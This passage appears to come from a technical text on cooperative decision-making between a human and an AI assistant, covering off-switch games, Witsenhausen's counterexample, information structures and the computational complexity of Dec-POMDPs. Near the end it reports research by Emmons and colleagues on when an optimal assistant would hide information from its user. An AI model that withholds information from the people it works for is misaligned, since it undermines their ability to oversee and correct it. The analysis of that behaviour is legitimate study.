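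The remaining gap of 1/4, between 7/4 and 2, arises because the players cannot talk. There are four combinations of version and code, and so 16 sets of combinations in which the code might run. Without talking, the players can pick out only 14 of these sets. For each type of code, the assistant can arrange for it to run on both versions, on neither, or on whichever versions the human approves. The human cannot see the code, so her list of approved versions is the same for both types. The players therefore cannot run exactly the compatible combinations, which would require her to approve legacy code only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0, or exactly the incompatible ones. Garber and colleagues show that, in general, the players' observations determine which sets of states they can pick out, and an optimal pair acts on the best of these sets.

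### Why a belief about the state is not enough

Unlike the decision-maker in a POMDP, a member of a team cannot forget her observations once she has updated her belief. Another example from Garber and colleagues shows this. The game has two random digits, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The human sees only the first and the assistant only the second. As before, the assistant can act, ask or stop. Acting earns 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they are the same, and stopping earns 0.

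Neither digit alone is evidence about whether the two differ, so the human's probability that they differ is 1/2 both before and after she looks at her digit. A single decision-maker with that belief would always act, which earns 1/2. But the best pair of policies earns 3/4. The assistant acts at once if its digit is 1 and asks if its digit is 2, and the human approves only if her digit is 1. They lose only when both digits are 1.

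We could describe the state of this game as "same" or "different". The human's belief about the state would then not depend on her digit, but she still has to answer differently for each digit. Her digit matters because the assistant asks only when its own digit is 2. If she gets a question and her digit is 1, she knows that the digits differ.

The players cannot solve this problem by sharing a single belief. Updating a joint belief with Bayes' rule requires both actions and both observations at every step, and neither player has all four. An outsider with access to both records could compute the joint belief, but the players could not act on it. Both players can compute a belief from their common information, and a planner can use it, but it leaves out what each player knows privately.

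As in the rescuers' problem, each player therefore needs a belief about the partner's record as well as about the world. In a longer game, the partner's record grows with every step, and the partner's actions may be the main evidence about it.

### What a question implies

Suppose the assistant in the File Deletion Game asks for approval. What should the human conclude about the code? That depends on when the assistant asks:

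| Assistant's policy | Code, if it asks | Value of approving on 1.0 | Value of approving on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all code | either type | −1 | +2 |
| Ask about modern code only | modern | −5 | +5 |
| Ask about legacy code only | legacy | +3 | −1 |

If the assistant asks only about modern code, she should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. If it asks only about legacy code, she should do the reverse. The question and her version number look the same to her in both cases, so she cannot choose the right answer without knowing the assistant's policy.

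If she does know it, her problem becomes an ordinary POMDP. Emmons and colleagues give the construction, which treats the assistant as part of the environment. Let $h^A$ be the assistant's record of everything it has observed and done. The enlarged state is the pair $(s, h^A)$. When the human takes action $a^H$, the assistant chooses $a^A$ according to its fixed policy, the world moves to $s'$, and the assistant observes $o^A$. The probability of all this is

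$$\pi^A(a^A \mid h^A)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)\; O^A(o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A),$$

where $O^A$ is the probability of the assistant's observation taken by itself. The new enlarged state consists of $s'$ and the old record with $a^A$ and $o^A$ added. The human then observes $o^H$ with probability

$$\frac{O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)}{O^A(o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)}.$$

This is the probability of the human's observation given the assistant's. If the noise in the two observations is independent, the fraction reduces to the probability of the human's observation alone, the form that Emmons and colleagues use. Bayes' rule then gives her a joint belief over the world and the assistant's record. If we set the reward to the average of $R(s, a^H, a^A)$ over the assistant's possible actions, the solution of this POMDP is her best response.

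Emmons and colleagues asked when the human can have calibrated beliefs, meaning that events she gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Their construction shows that she can if she knows the game and the assistant's policy. If she is unsure of the policy, she can start with a probability distribution over possible policies and update that too. Her beliefs will then be calibrated if the initial distribution was. If the assistant changes its policy between plays of the game, she also needs to know its rule for doing so.

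However, the construction does not find an optimal pair. The transition probabilities in the human's POMDP depend on the assistant's policy, so she faces a different POMDP for each policy the assistant might have. The assistant's POMDP depends on her policy in the same way. Solving the two in turn is the alternating search that can end at a poor equilibrium. Solving the human's POMDP for every possible assistant policy would find the optimum, but all but the smallest games have far too many policies for this.

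Garrido-Merchán warns that treating the partner as part of the environment also fails when both players are learning at once, because neither policy stays fixed.

### Actions that earn a payoff and carry information

The human can draw conclusions from a question, so by asking, the assistant lets her choose and also gives her evidence about the code. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication that can give her one bit of information about what the assistant has observed.

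With the original payoffs, the human can ignore this bit and still play her part in the optimal pair. That pair gains 3/4 over always asking because the assistant handles legacy code by itself.

The bit does matter in the variant where modern code on version 2.0 earns only 0.5. In the optimal policy pair, the assistant asks only about legacy code and stops on modern code. A human on version 1.0 who knows this approves, and the two earn 3, but a human who ignored the bit would refuse.

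Once the players rely on such a convention, breaking it lowers their expected payoff. In the original game, the human normally takes a question to mean that the code is modern. If the assistant also asked about legacy code, the human would refuse the code on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. Legacy code's contribution to the expected payoff would fall from 1/2 to −1/4. The assistant therefore has to consider both what an action achieves and what the human will conclude from it.

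### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a two-step problem in which the whole difficulty comes from this double role of actions. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, set it out as follows. An initial state $X_0$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees $X_0$ exactly and adds an amount $U_1$, which gives $X_1 = X_0 + U_1$. The second controller sees only a noisy reading $Y = X_1 + N$, where $N$ is standard normal noise, and subtracts an amount $U_2$, leaving $X_2 = X_1 - U_2$. Together they want to minimise

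$$J = k^2\,\mathbb{E}[U_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[X_2^2].$$

The cost penalises the first controller's effort and the final state's distance from 0, but not the second controller's effort. The first controller sees the initial state $X_0$ exactly, while the second sees only a noisy reading. If the second also saw $X_0$, the first could do nothing and the second could bring the state exactly to 0, for a total cost of 0. Zhu and Başar (2026) prove in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* that a chain of any length can also achieve a total cost of 0 if each controller receives all earlier observations and intermediate states are not penalised.

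The first controller can help by shrinking the state, so that the second controller has less to remove, or by moving the state to a value where the noisy reading is easy to interpret. *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) calls this combination the "dual role of control".

Everything in the problem is linear, quadratic or normal, which in simpler control problems guarantees that linear rules are optimal. Suppose the first controller uses one, so that $X_1 = \alpha X_0$. The second controller's best response is then also linear, and the cost is

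$$J(\alpha) = k^2(1-\alpha)^2\sigma^2 + \frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2}.$$

The most studied case is $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. If the first controller does nothing ($\alpha = 1$), the cost is $25/26 \approx 0.9615$. If it cancels the state completely ($\alpha = 0$), the cost is 1. Zhu and Başar calculate a cost of 0.96 for the best linear rules, which is only 0.16% lower than the cost of doing nothing. One of the two rules ($\alpha \approx 0.958$) leaves the state almost unchanged, and the other ($\alpha \approx 0.042$) removes nearly all of it.

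Linear rules do badly because they can only rescale the state. $X_1$ remains normally distributed, with some variance $v$, and the second controller's mean squared error is $v/(1+v)$. This error is close to 1 unless $v$ is small, and making $v$ small requires nearly as large a control input as cancelling the state.

A nonlinear rule can sort the states into groups. Suppose the first controller moves every positive state to 4 and every negative state to −4. The second controller then needs to work out only the sign. It subtracts 4 if its reading is positive and −4 if it is negative. The noise would have to exceed 4 standard deviations in the wrong direction to cause a mistake, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. The first controller's effort costs

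$$0.04 \times \Big(4^2 - 2 \times 4 \times 5\sqrt{2/\pi} + 5^2\Big) \approx 0.363,$$

and mistakes add about 0.002. Zhu and Başar prove that the total is below 0.3742, and they get it down to about 0.3648 by adjusting the two levels and the second controller's response. This simple rule costs well under half as much as the best linear one.

More levels reduce the cost further, because the first controller then has less distance to cover. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) finds a seven-step staircase, at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8, with a cost of 0.1712. Neighbouring steps are more than six noise standard deviations apart, so the second controller rarely confuses them. The paper also reports an earlier finding that slightly sloped steps do better than flat ones. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*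 (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) reached 0.16692462, the lowest cost known at the time. Lu and Li credit Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose with a later improvement.

| First controller's rule, for $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$ | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cancel the state | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Two levels | 0.3648 |
| Seven steps | 0.1712 |
| Best numerical solution in 2012 | 0.1669 |

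The best pair of linear rules is an equilibrium, even though another pair has about a sixth of its cost. If the second controller's rule is linear, the first controller faces a quadratic cost for each value of $X_0$, and its best response is also linear. An alternating search that starts from a linear rule therefore produces only linear rules and never finds a pair with cost below 0.96. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, show that the two policies in a person-by-person optimal pair must satisfy two coupled nonlinear integral equations, which they solve numerically.

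Linear rules can fall short by much more than in the standard case. Lu and Li report a result by Mitter and Sahai that, for suitable sequences of $k$ and $\sigma$, staircase strategies beat the best linear strategy by an arbitrarily large factor. They also note that Bansal and Başar studied a family of similar problems and proved that linear rules are optimal when the cost contains no product of the two controllers' decisions. In Witsenhausen's problem, $\mathbb{E}[X_2^2]$ does contain such a product. Signalling through actions therefore does not always require complicated policies.

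### Has anyone solved it?

More than half a century later, mathematicians have solved part of the problem. Lu and Li proved exactly when linear rules are optimal. If $\sigma \le 1/2$, they are optimal for every $k$. If $\sigma > 1/2$, they are optimal when $k$ is at least

$$k_c(\sigma) = (2 - q)\sqrt{1 - q^2},$$

where $q$ is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies $\sigma^2 q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1$. In that region, the optimal pair is unique, and finding it only requires solving one equation for $\alpha$.

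For $\sigma = 5$, the threshold is about 1.98, so the standard case with $k = 0.2$ is deep in the nonlinear region. So is $k = 1$, which *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* described as having a linear optimum. The proof by Lu and Li suggests how numerical work could miss this. They improve on a linear rule by moving all extremely large initial states, those beyond a distant cutoff, to a single level. Such states are so rare that the improvement may be too small for a numerical search to detect.

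In the nonlinear region, an optimal pair exists, but nobody has a formula for it. Lu and Li proved that the first controller's optimal rule cannot be "tame", a technical term for functions in certain well-behaved families. Any rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces is tame, so no staircase with finitely many steps can be exactly optimal. In an optimal rule, the ratio $X_1/X_0$ keeps oscillating between different values, however large $X_0$ becomes.

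Good approximations are still possible. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) shows that Witsenhausen's problem meets the conditions of its approximation theorems, so rules with finitely many levels can come as close to the optimal cost as desired. Lu and Li also describe work by Grover, Park and Sahai that determines the optimal cost to within a constant factor for all values of $k$ and $\sigma$. These results may be enough for a designer who needs a good policy pair rather than an optimal one.

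Longer chains bring a further difficulty, because a controller in the middle has to interpret a noisy reading of the state and shape the next reading with the same action. Zhu and Başar study a chain of three controllers, allowing only linear rules for the first two and setting $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. They find three local optima numerically. In one, the first controller cancels nearly all of the state. In another, the first two controllers leave almost everything to the last. In the third, a relay, the first two share the work. The relay has the lowest cost, about 0.90 compared with 0.96 for the others. As the variance of the initial state rises, the arrangement with the lowest cost switches abruptly from cancelling to the relay at about 21.9, and from the relay to leaving the work to the last controller at about 28.2. A small change in the game can therefore require all the players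 to change their policies together.

### When more information helps a team

A single decision-maker is never worse off with more information, because she can ignore it. But Emmons and colleagues note that when players have conflicting interests, giving everyone the same information can leave every player worse off. A team with a common payoff is closer to the single decision-maker, but "more information" has to be defined carefully.

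For one person, an observation becomes less informative if noise is added to it, which economists call garbling. The File Deletion Game shows the effect. Suppose the assistant reads the code type correctly with probability $q$, which is at least 1/2. If the human approves only on version 2.0, running code that looks like legacy code adds $q/2$ to the expected payoff, while asking about it adds $(5-6q)/4$. Running is better only if $q > 5/8$. The optimal payoff is

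$$\max\big(1,\ 2q - \tfrac{1}{4}\big).$$

A perfect reading gives the full payoff of 7/4. Extra noise never raises the payoff, which falls steadily until $q = 5/8$. From there on, the assistant does at least as well by asking about everything.

With two players, a garbling randomly turns a pair of observations into a new pair. It is independent if it adds noise to each player's observation separately, without using the other's. It is coordinated if it applies one of several independent garblings, chosen by a random draw that doesn't depend on the state or on what either player sees. For example, a power cut that sometimes blanks both players' screens at once is a coordinated garbling, because the screens go blank together but neither ever shows anything derived from the other.

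An observation structure is a rule for what each player sees in each state. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya proved in 2010 that one observation structure allows at least as high an optimal payoff as a second in every finite one-round game with a common payoff if and only if the second is a coordinated garbling of the first. Garber and colleagues apply this theorem to off-switch games.

Half of the theorem is easy to see, because players with better observations can imitate players with worse ones. Each adds the required noise to its observation and follows the policy it would have used with the noisy version. If the noise is coordinated, they also need a shared random draw to select which garbling to imitate. But, as with the shared coin toss, some policy pair does at least as well without the draw.

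The argument fails if the garbling mixes the two players' observations. In the game with two digits, each player sees one digit and the best pair earns 3/4. If the human instead sees only whether the digits differ, and the assistant sees nothing, the new observations are a garbling of the old ones, because anyone who knows both digits can work out whether they differ. Together, the players now know less, since they can't recover either digit. But their payoff rises to 1, because the assistant can always ask and the human can approve when the digits differ.

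The gain comes from implicit communication in the garbling. Producing the human's new observation requires comparing her digit with the assistant's, and the result gives her the one fact they needed to share. She could not have produced this observation from her own digit, even with a shared random draw. The garbling is therefore not coordinated, so it is not a loss of information in the theorem's sense.

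Showing the human only whether the digits differ does not help in every game, so neither observation structure is always better. Suppose that acting earns 1 if the first digit is 1 and loses 1 if it is 2. With the original observations, the human approves when she sees a 1, and the pair earns 1/2 on average. If she sees only whether the digits differ, she has no evidence about the first digit, and the pair earns 0.

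The theorem compares optimal policy pairs, so it does not apply to a team that plays suboptimally. Garber and colleagues show that if the human ignores what the assistant's question implies, giving her better observations can lower the payoff, even when the assistant plays a best response. The theorem also assumes the observations are fixed before anyone acts. Emmons and colleagues point out that in games with several rounds, the players can change what they see through their own actions.

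## How hard it is to compute an optimal pair

The File Deletion Game has 36 deterministic policy pairs, few enough to check by hand, but the number explodes when a game has more steps. Suppose a player can receive $k$ different observations at each step and takes its first action before any of them arrive. Over a horizon of $T$ steps, it may have to act after no observations, after any of $k$ single observations, after any of $k^2$ sequences of two, and so on. That makes

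$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{T-1} = \frac{k^T - 1}{k - 1}$$

observation histories. A deterministic policy assigns an action to each of them, so a player with $m$ actions has $m^{(k^T-1)/(k-1)}$ policies, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out. The number of pairs is the product of the two players' numbers. With two actions and two observations each, the counts are as follows:

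| Horizon | Histories per player | Policies per player | Policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

A computer that evaluated a billion pairs per second would take about a second for horizon 4 and about 146 years for horizon 5. Each additional step squares the number of pairs and then multiplies it by four.

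These histories leave out the player's own actions because a deterministic policy and the observations so far determine them. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* counts histories that include both actions and observations, which gives 85 histories and about $4 \times 10^{25}$ policies per player at horizon 4. The extra policies differ from the others only in what a player would do after actions it never takes.

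The number of joint policies also grows rapidly with the number of agents. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) limits this growth by sorting agents into a fixed number of groups and recording only how many in each group follow each policy. The number of combinations then grows polynomially with the number of agents, but only if the horizon is fixed. This does not help a human and an AI with a long task, because their difficulty comes from the horizon.

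A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions is not necessarily hard. An MDP with 100 states and two actions has $2^{100}$ policies that ignore the time step, yet a computer can solve it quickly by working through the states. A hardness proof has to rule out every such shortcut. The usual method is a reduction, a procedure that turns any instance of a problem known to be hard into a game whose optimal payoff gives the answer to that instance. A fast method for solving the games would then also solve the original problem quickly.

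### One round

In a one-round game, a policy just lists one action for each observation, but an off-switch game in which each player has 50 possible observations has $6^{50}$ policy pairs, or about $8 \times 10^{38}$. The assistant's best reply to any given human policy is easy to find, so a planner needs to try only the human's $2^{50}$ policies, which is still about $10^{15}$.

Garber and colleagues proved that deciding whether some policy pair in an off-switch game has an expected payoff of at least $k$ is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed pair is easy to check. For each combination of human and assistant observations, the checker looks up the pair's actions, then adds up the payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

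The proof of hardness starts from MAX-CUT, a standard NP-complete problem about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are linked by lines, called edges. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges that run from one group to the other. MAX-CUT asks whether a graph has a cut of size at least $k$. Given a graph with $n$ vertices, Garber and colleagues build this game:

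1. Chance draws two vertices independently, with all $n$ equally likely each time. The human sees one and the assistant sees the other.
2. The assistant acts, asks or stops, and the human approves or refuses if it asks. If the action does not go ahead, the payoff is 0.
3. If the action goes ahead, the payoff is $n^2$ if an edge links the two vertices, $-n^4$ if they are the same vertex, and 0 otherwise.

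Each combination of vertices has probability $1/n^2$. Acting on a linked combination therefore adds 1 to the expected payoff, and acting on a coincidence subtracts $n^2$. The game has at most $n(n-1)$ linked combinations, so the gain from acting on all of them is smaller than the loss from acting on a single coincidence.

In any pair with a positive payoff, the assistant therefore never acts without asking, because the human might hold the same vertex. For the same reason, it never asks about a vertex on which the human would approve. The vertices on which the human approves and those on which the assistant asks thus form disjoint sets, and the expected payoff is the number of edges between them. Any vertex in neither set can be added to either one without reducing that number, so the two sets extend to a cut of at least that size. Conversely, given any cut, the policy pair in which the human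 approves on one side and the assistant asks on the other has a payoff equal to the size of the cut. For any $k \ge 1$, the game therefore has a pair worth at least $k$ exactly when the graph has a cut of size at least $k$.

The smallest interesting case is a triangle, with three vertices and an edge between every two of them. Here $n^2 = 9$ and $n^4 = 81$, so the payoffs for acting are:

| | Assistant sees 1 | Assistant sees 2 | Assistant sees 3 |
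|---|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | −81 | +9 | +9 |
| Human sees 2 | +9 | −81 | +9 |
| Human sees 3 | +9 | +9 | −81 |

Suppose the human approves only on vertex 1, and the assistant asks on vertices 2 and 3 and stops on vertex 1. The action goes ahead in two of the nine combinations, for an expected payoff of $(9 + 9)/9 = 2$. If the assistant also asked on vertex 1, the payoff would fall to $(9 + 9 - 81)/9 = -7$. No pair can achieve a payoff of 3, because that would require cutting all three edges, and any cut leaves two of the three vertices on the same side. The optimal payoff is therefore 2. Six of the 216 deterministic pairs achieve it, since any of the three vertices can be the one on its own, and it can be either the only vertex on which the human approves or the only one on which the assistant asks.

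In a larger graph, the best place for each vertex depends on where its neighbours go, and their best places depend on their own neighbours. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for all off-switch games would give us one for every problem in NP, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

Similar results are much older. Bernstein and colleagues cite the proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that general team problems are NP-hard, and a 1982 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that a simple decentralised decision problem is NP-complete with only two decision-makers. In 1986, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis pointed out that decentralised control of an MDP must therefore be NP-hard. The MAX-CUT reduction shows that the problem remains hard even if the pair only has to decide whether one action goes ahead.

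The computation becomes easy if the human ignores what the assistant's question implies. Garber and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that works out her answer for each of her observations and then finds the assistant's best response. They regard this as a reason to study such humans. But ignoring the implication can reduce the pair's payoff. In the triangle game, acting is worth $(-81 + 9 + 9)/3 = -21$ on average whatever vertex she sees, so she always refuses. The assistant then can do no better than stop, and the pair earns 0 instead of 2.

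### Many rounds

With many rounds, even a proposed solution is hard to check, because a policy may need exponentially many entries. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete, and the easier half of their proof shows that it is in NEXP. Because the horizon is shorter than the number of states, an algorithm can write down a joint policy in exponential time. It can then compute the belief state after every possible sequence of joint observations and add up the expected rewards, which also takes exponential time.

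The harder half is a reduction from a tiling problem. An instance consists of some types of square tile, a list of which types may be placed side by side, a list of which may be placed one above the other, and a board size $n$. The problem is to decide whether tiles of these types can cover the $n \times n$ board while obeying both lists, with a specified tile $t_0$ in the top left corner. The instance gives $n$ in binary, so a few digits can describe a very large board. For example, if $n$ is 1,024, eleven binary digits describe a board of more than a million squares.

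Bernstein and colleagues turned this into a game that cross-examines the players. Coin flips choose two squares at random, one bit at a time. One square is revealed to each player, and neither player sees the other's square. For the board of 1,024 by 1,024, this takes 40 steps, because each square has two coordinates of ten bits. Each player then names a tile. The pair receives a reward of −1 if its answers break any of these rules, and 0 otherwise:

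- If the players have the same square, they must name the same tile.
- If player 1 has the corner square, player 1 must name $t_0$.
- If player 2's square is immediately to the right of player 1's, the two tiles must be allowed side by side.
- If player 2's square is immediately below player 1's, the two tiles must be allowed one above the other.

If a correct tiling exists, the players can agree on one in advance and answer from it, and they never lose anything. Conversely, if a pair of policies has an expected reward of exactly 0, it breaks no rule for any two squares that chance might choose, even though each play of the game uses only two. A deterministic policy assigns a tile to every square, so it defines a complete tiling. The same-square rule forces the two players' tilings to be identical, and the other rules make this shared tiling correct.

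The proof depends on each player seeing only one of the two squares. Consider a $4 \times 4$ board with two types of tile, $t_0$ and $t_1$. Any tile may go above any other, but the only pair allowed side by side is $t_0$ on the left and $t_1$ on the right. No correct tiling exists, because nothing may go to the right of $t_1$ and each row has four squares. A single player who saw both squares would still never lose, because she could name $t_0$ and then $t_1$ if the second square was immediately to the right of the first, and $t_0$ twice otherwise.

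Two separated players cannot adapt their answers in this way. They do best by using the row $t_0, t_1, t_0, t_1$ throughout, which breaks the side-by-side rule once in each row. Four of the $16 \times 16 = 256$ equally likely combinations of squares expose a mistake, so the best expected reward is $-4/256 = -1/64$.

A reduction has to be compact as well as correct. Storing both squares in the game's state would take $n^4$ possible values, about a trillion for the 1,024 by 1,024 board. The state therefore records only what the rules require, such as whether the two squares have matched so far or could still turn out to be neighbours, and each player remembers its own square. The coin flips generate the binary digits of each coordinate, starting with the last. Adding 1 to a binary number turns a run of final 1s into 0s and the next 0 into 1, and leaves the other digits unchanged, so a small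 automaton can check for neighbours as the digits arrive.

In this proof, the relation between the squares is hidden from both players. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-MDPs, where pooled observations reveal the whole state, are equally hard with three or more players, but they left the two-player case open. In the 2002 journal version, they proved that two-player Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete too.

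In the improved game, the players choose their tiles before the game computes how their squares are related. They then repeat their squares bit by bit, and the game computes the relation from these reports. It also checks one bit of each player's report against the original, and a wrong answer gives the pair a reward of −1. Neither player knows which of its own bits is being checked, so any lie would risk a penalty. Planning for two players therefore remains hard when they together know everything about the state but each knows only a part, so noisy sensors are not the only source of difficulty.

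These results are stronger than the one for off-switch games, because mathematicians have proved that P differs from NEXP but not that it differs from NP. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every Dec-POMDP. Most complexity theorists also believe that NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If they are right, even exponential time is not always enough.

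Computation is even harder when players have conflicting goals. In *Competition Adds Complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask whether one of two opposing teams has a strategy with a positive expected reward. This problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, which answers any question in NP in one step.

### From one decision-maker to two

The table shows how the difficulty grows from one model to the next. The finite-horizon entries assume a horizon shorter than the number of states.

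| Model | Finite horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | polynomial time, with discounting |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Dec-MDP, two or more players | NEXP-complete | undecidable |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more players | NEXP-complete | undecidable |

The assumption about the horizon matters because a game description can give a horizon of a billion steps in only 30 binary digits, and then even an exponentially long table may be too short to hold a policy. Bernstein and colleagues left open the exact complexity for arbitrary horizons.

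An infinite-horizon MDP remains easy to solve because its optimal values are the solution to a linear program with one variable per state. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several definitions of long-run reward, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy earns at least a given amount $K$. Dec-POMDPs inherit this result because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one player. To extend the result to Dec-MDPs, Bernstein and colleagues add to a POMDP a dummy player who sees the whole state but can neither affect it nor earn anything.

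Undecidability matters less in practice if rewards are discounted. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step $T$ adds at most $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$ to the total. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this is less than 0.01 after 66 steps, so a planner can ignore later steps with almost no loss. An algorithm that considers longer and longer horizons will eventually determine whether the optimum is above or below $K$, unless the two are exactly equal, in which case it might run forever. But 66 steps are far too many for an exhaustive search, because with two possible observations at each step, one player's policy table would need about $7 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

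### Settling for an approximate solution

A designer might accept a pair that is close to optimal. The tiling game does not show that finding such a pair is hard, because both players can simply always answer $t_0$. They can then lose only if their squares are neighbours, which happens in fewer than two in a million games on the 1,024 by 1,024 board. Their expected reward is therefore within two millionths of the best possible, whether or not a correct tiling exists.

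To prove that the optimal payoff is hard even to approximate, we need a reduction to games in which yes and no answers to the original problem give very different optimal payoffs. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich et al., 2003) models teams as multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a verifier questions several provers who cannot talk to one another and who try to convince it that a claim is true. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that two provers are enough for every problem in NEXP. If the claim is true, the provers can convince the verifier, but if it is false, they will probably fail whatever they say. When the payoff is the chance of convincing the verifier, even a rough estimate of the optimal payoff distinguishes true claims from false ones.

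Rabinovich and colleagues showed that approximation cannot lower some complexity bounds. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) explain in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that, as a result, approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP is still a NEXP problem. A designer who accepts a slightly suboptimal solution therefore still faces this worst-case complexity.

Some games that are hard to solve optimally are easy to approximate. In a MAX-CUT game, the players could toss a coin for each vertex before play begins to decide whether it goes on the human's approval list or the assistant's asking list. Each edge then has a one-half chance of running between the lists, so on average the pair earns at least half the optimum. In the triangle game, this gives an average of 1.5 out of a possible 2.

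### Players who do not affect each other

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for kinds of game that are easier to solve. One of their examples has two robots on a grid that cannot see each other and want to meet as soon as possible. The state divides into two parts, one for each robot's position. The game has independent transitions if each part changes only with its own robot's actions:

$$T\big((s_1', s_2') \mid (s_1, s_2), a_1, a_2\big) = T_1(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)\; T_2(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2).$$

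The problem has independent observations if what each robot sees also depends only on its own part of the state and its own actions. Transitions are not independent if both robots can push the same obstacle, and observations are not independent if one robot carries a torch that lights up the other's surroundings.

If both conditions hold and each player sees its own part of the state exactly, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete, because a player's history no longer contains any information about its partner. With the partner's policy fixed, the player faces an ordinary MDP over its own part of the state, with a reward averaged over what the partner might be doing at each step. It can respond optimally using only its current position and the time. On a grid of 100 cells over 20 steps, such a policy has 2,000 entries, while a table of histories could be vastly longer. An algorithm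 can therefore write down a pair of these policies and check it in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP.

The MAX-CUT game shows that computing an optimal pair is NP-hard even when only the shared payoff links the players. Chance draws the two vertices independently, each player sees its own vertex exactly, and neither can change the other's. The human can choose her answer before she hears whether the assistant has asked, because her answer counts only if it has.

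An assistant that works on its user's computer will rarely meet these conditions. If it edits a file that she later opens, it changes both her part of the world and what she observes. Independence is more plausible for a short task in which the two gather separate facts and then make a decision, as in the File Deletion Game.

### What this means for a particular human and AI

Complexity results describe how the difficulty of the worst cases in a family of games grows as the games get larger. They do not apply to any single game of fixed size or show that typical games are hard. The games in the proofs are artificial, with rewards designed to encode a puzzle. Even a tiling game can be easy. If there are two colours of tile and neighbouring squares must differ, the solution is a chessboard pattern, and each player's policy is simple to state: choose the colour according to whether the sum of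 the square's coordinates is odd or even.

Algorithms often do well in practice. Sinha and colleagues tested a polynomial-time method that reached near-optimal payoffs on several standard test problems, although it guarantees only a local optimum. But the hardness results rule out a method that is both fast and optimal for every game. This applies to learning algorithms as well as to planners that search through policies, and a faster computer extends the solvable horizon by only a step or two.

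Emmons and colleagues mostly describe when an optimal assistant would hide information from a human. They note that NEXP-hardness could make an assistant either more or less likely to do this. In some environments, good policies that hide information are intractable to find and good open policies are easy to find, while in others the reverse is true. A task may also be hard for reasons that have little to do with whether to hide information. For example, an assistant might need a complicated analysis to work out which software versions are compatible, but could then easily decide whether to hide the incompatible ones from its user. Emmons and colleagues therefore think their results remain useful in complex environments, but accept that they can make less definite claims about assistants that do not play optimally.

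Emmons and colleagues also see complexity as an argument for communication. If the human and the AI share all their private information, they can act as one decision-maker, and their Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so they are probably easier to solve than Dec-POMDPs. Goldman and Zilberstein find that adding communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged for every class of problem they study, but they allow messages to have a cost, while Emmons and colleagues assume that the players share everything. If talking takes time or attention, the players must also plan when a message is worth sending. If every message costs more than it could gain, the problem is the same as the original one without communication.

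## Replacing two decision-makers with one planner

A single planner can write policies for both the human and the AI before the game starts, even if the two never exchange a message. This reduces two decision-makers to one, so methods designed for POMDPs become relevant again. But the planner has to choose rules that map each player's observations to actions, rather than choosing the actions directly, because the right action depends on observations that only the players will see.

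### Building policies from the last step backwards

A deterministic policy for a game with several steps is a tree. The root is the first action, and one branch for each possible observation leads to a smaller tree for the remaining steps. The dynamic programming algorithm that Bernstein and colleagues introduced in 2004 starts with trees for the last step, which are single actions, and combines them into trees for the last two steps, the last three, and so on. If a player has $m$ actions, $k$ observations and $N_t$ trees of depth $t$, then

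$$N_{t+1} = m\,N_t^{\,k}.$$

With two actions and two observations, this gives 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 trees, as many as in an exhaustive search. The algorithm saves work by deleting useless trees before building on them.

To find them, it needs the value of every combination of trees. Let $v(s, p, q)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ if the human follows tree $p$ and the AI follows tree $q$. Writing $a_p$ for the root action of $p$ and $p_o$ for the subtree after observation $o$,

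$$v(s,p,q) = R(s,a_p,a_q) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_p,a_q) \sum_{o^H,\,o^A} O(o^H,o^A \mid s',a_p,a_q)\; v(s', p_{o^H}, q_{o^A}).$$

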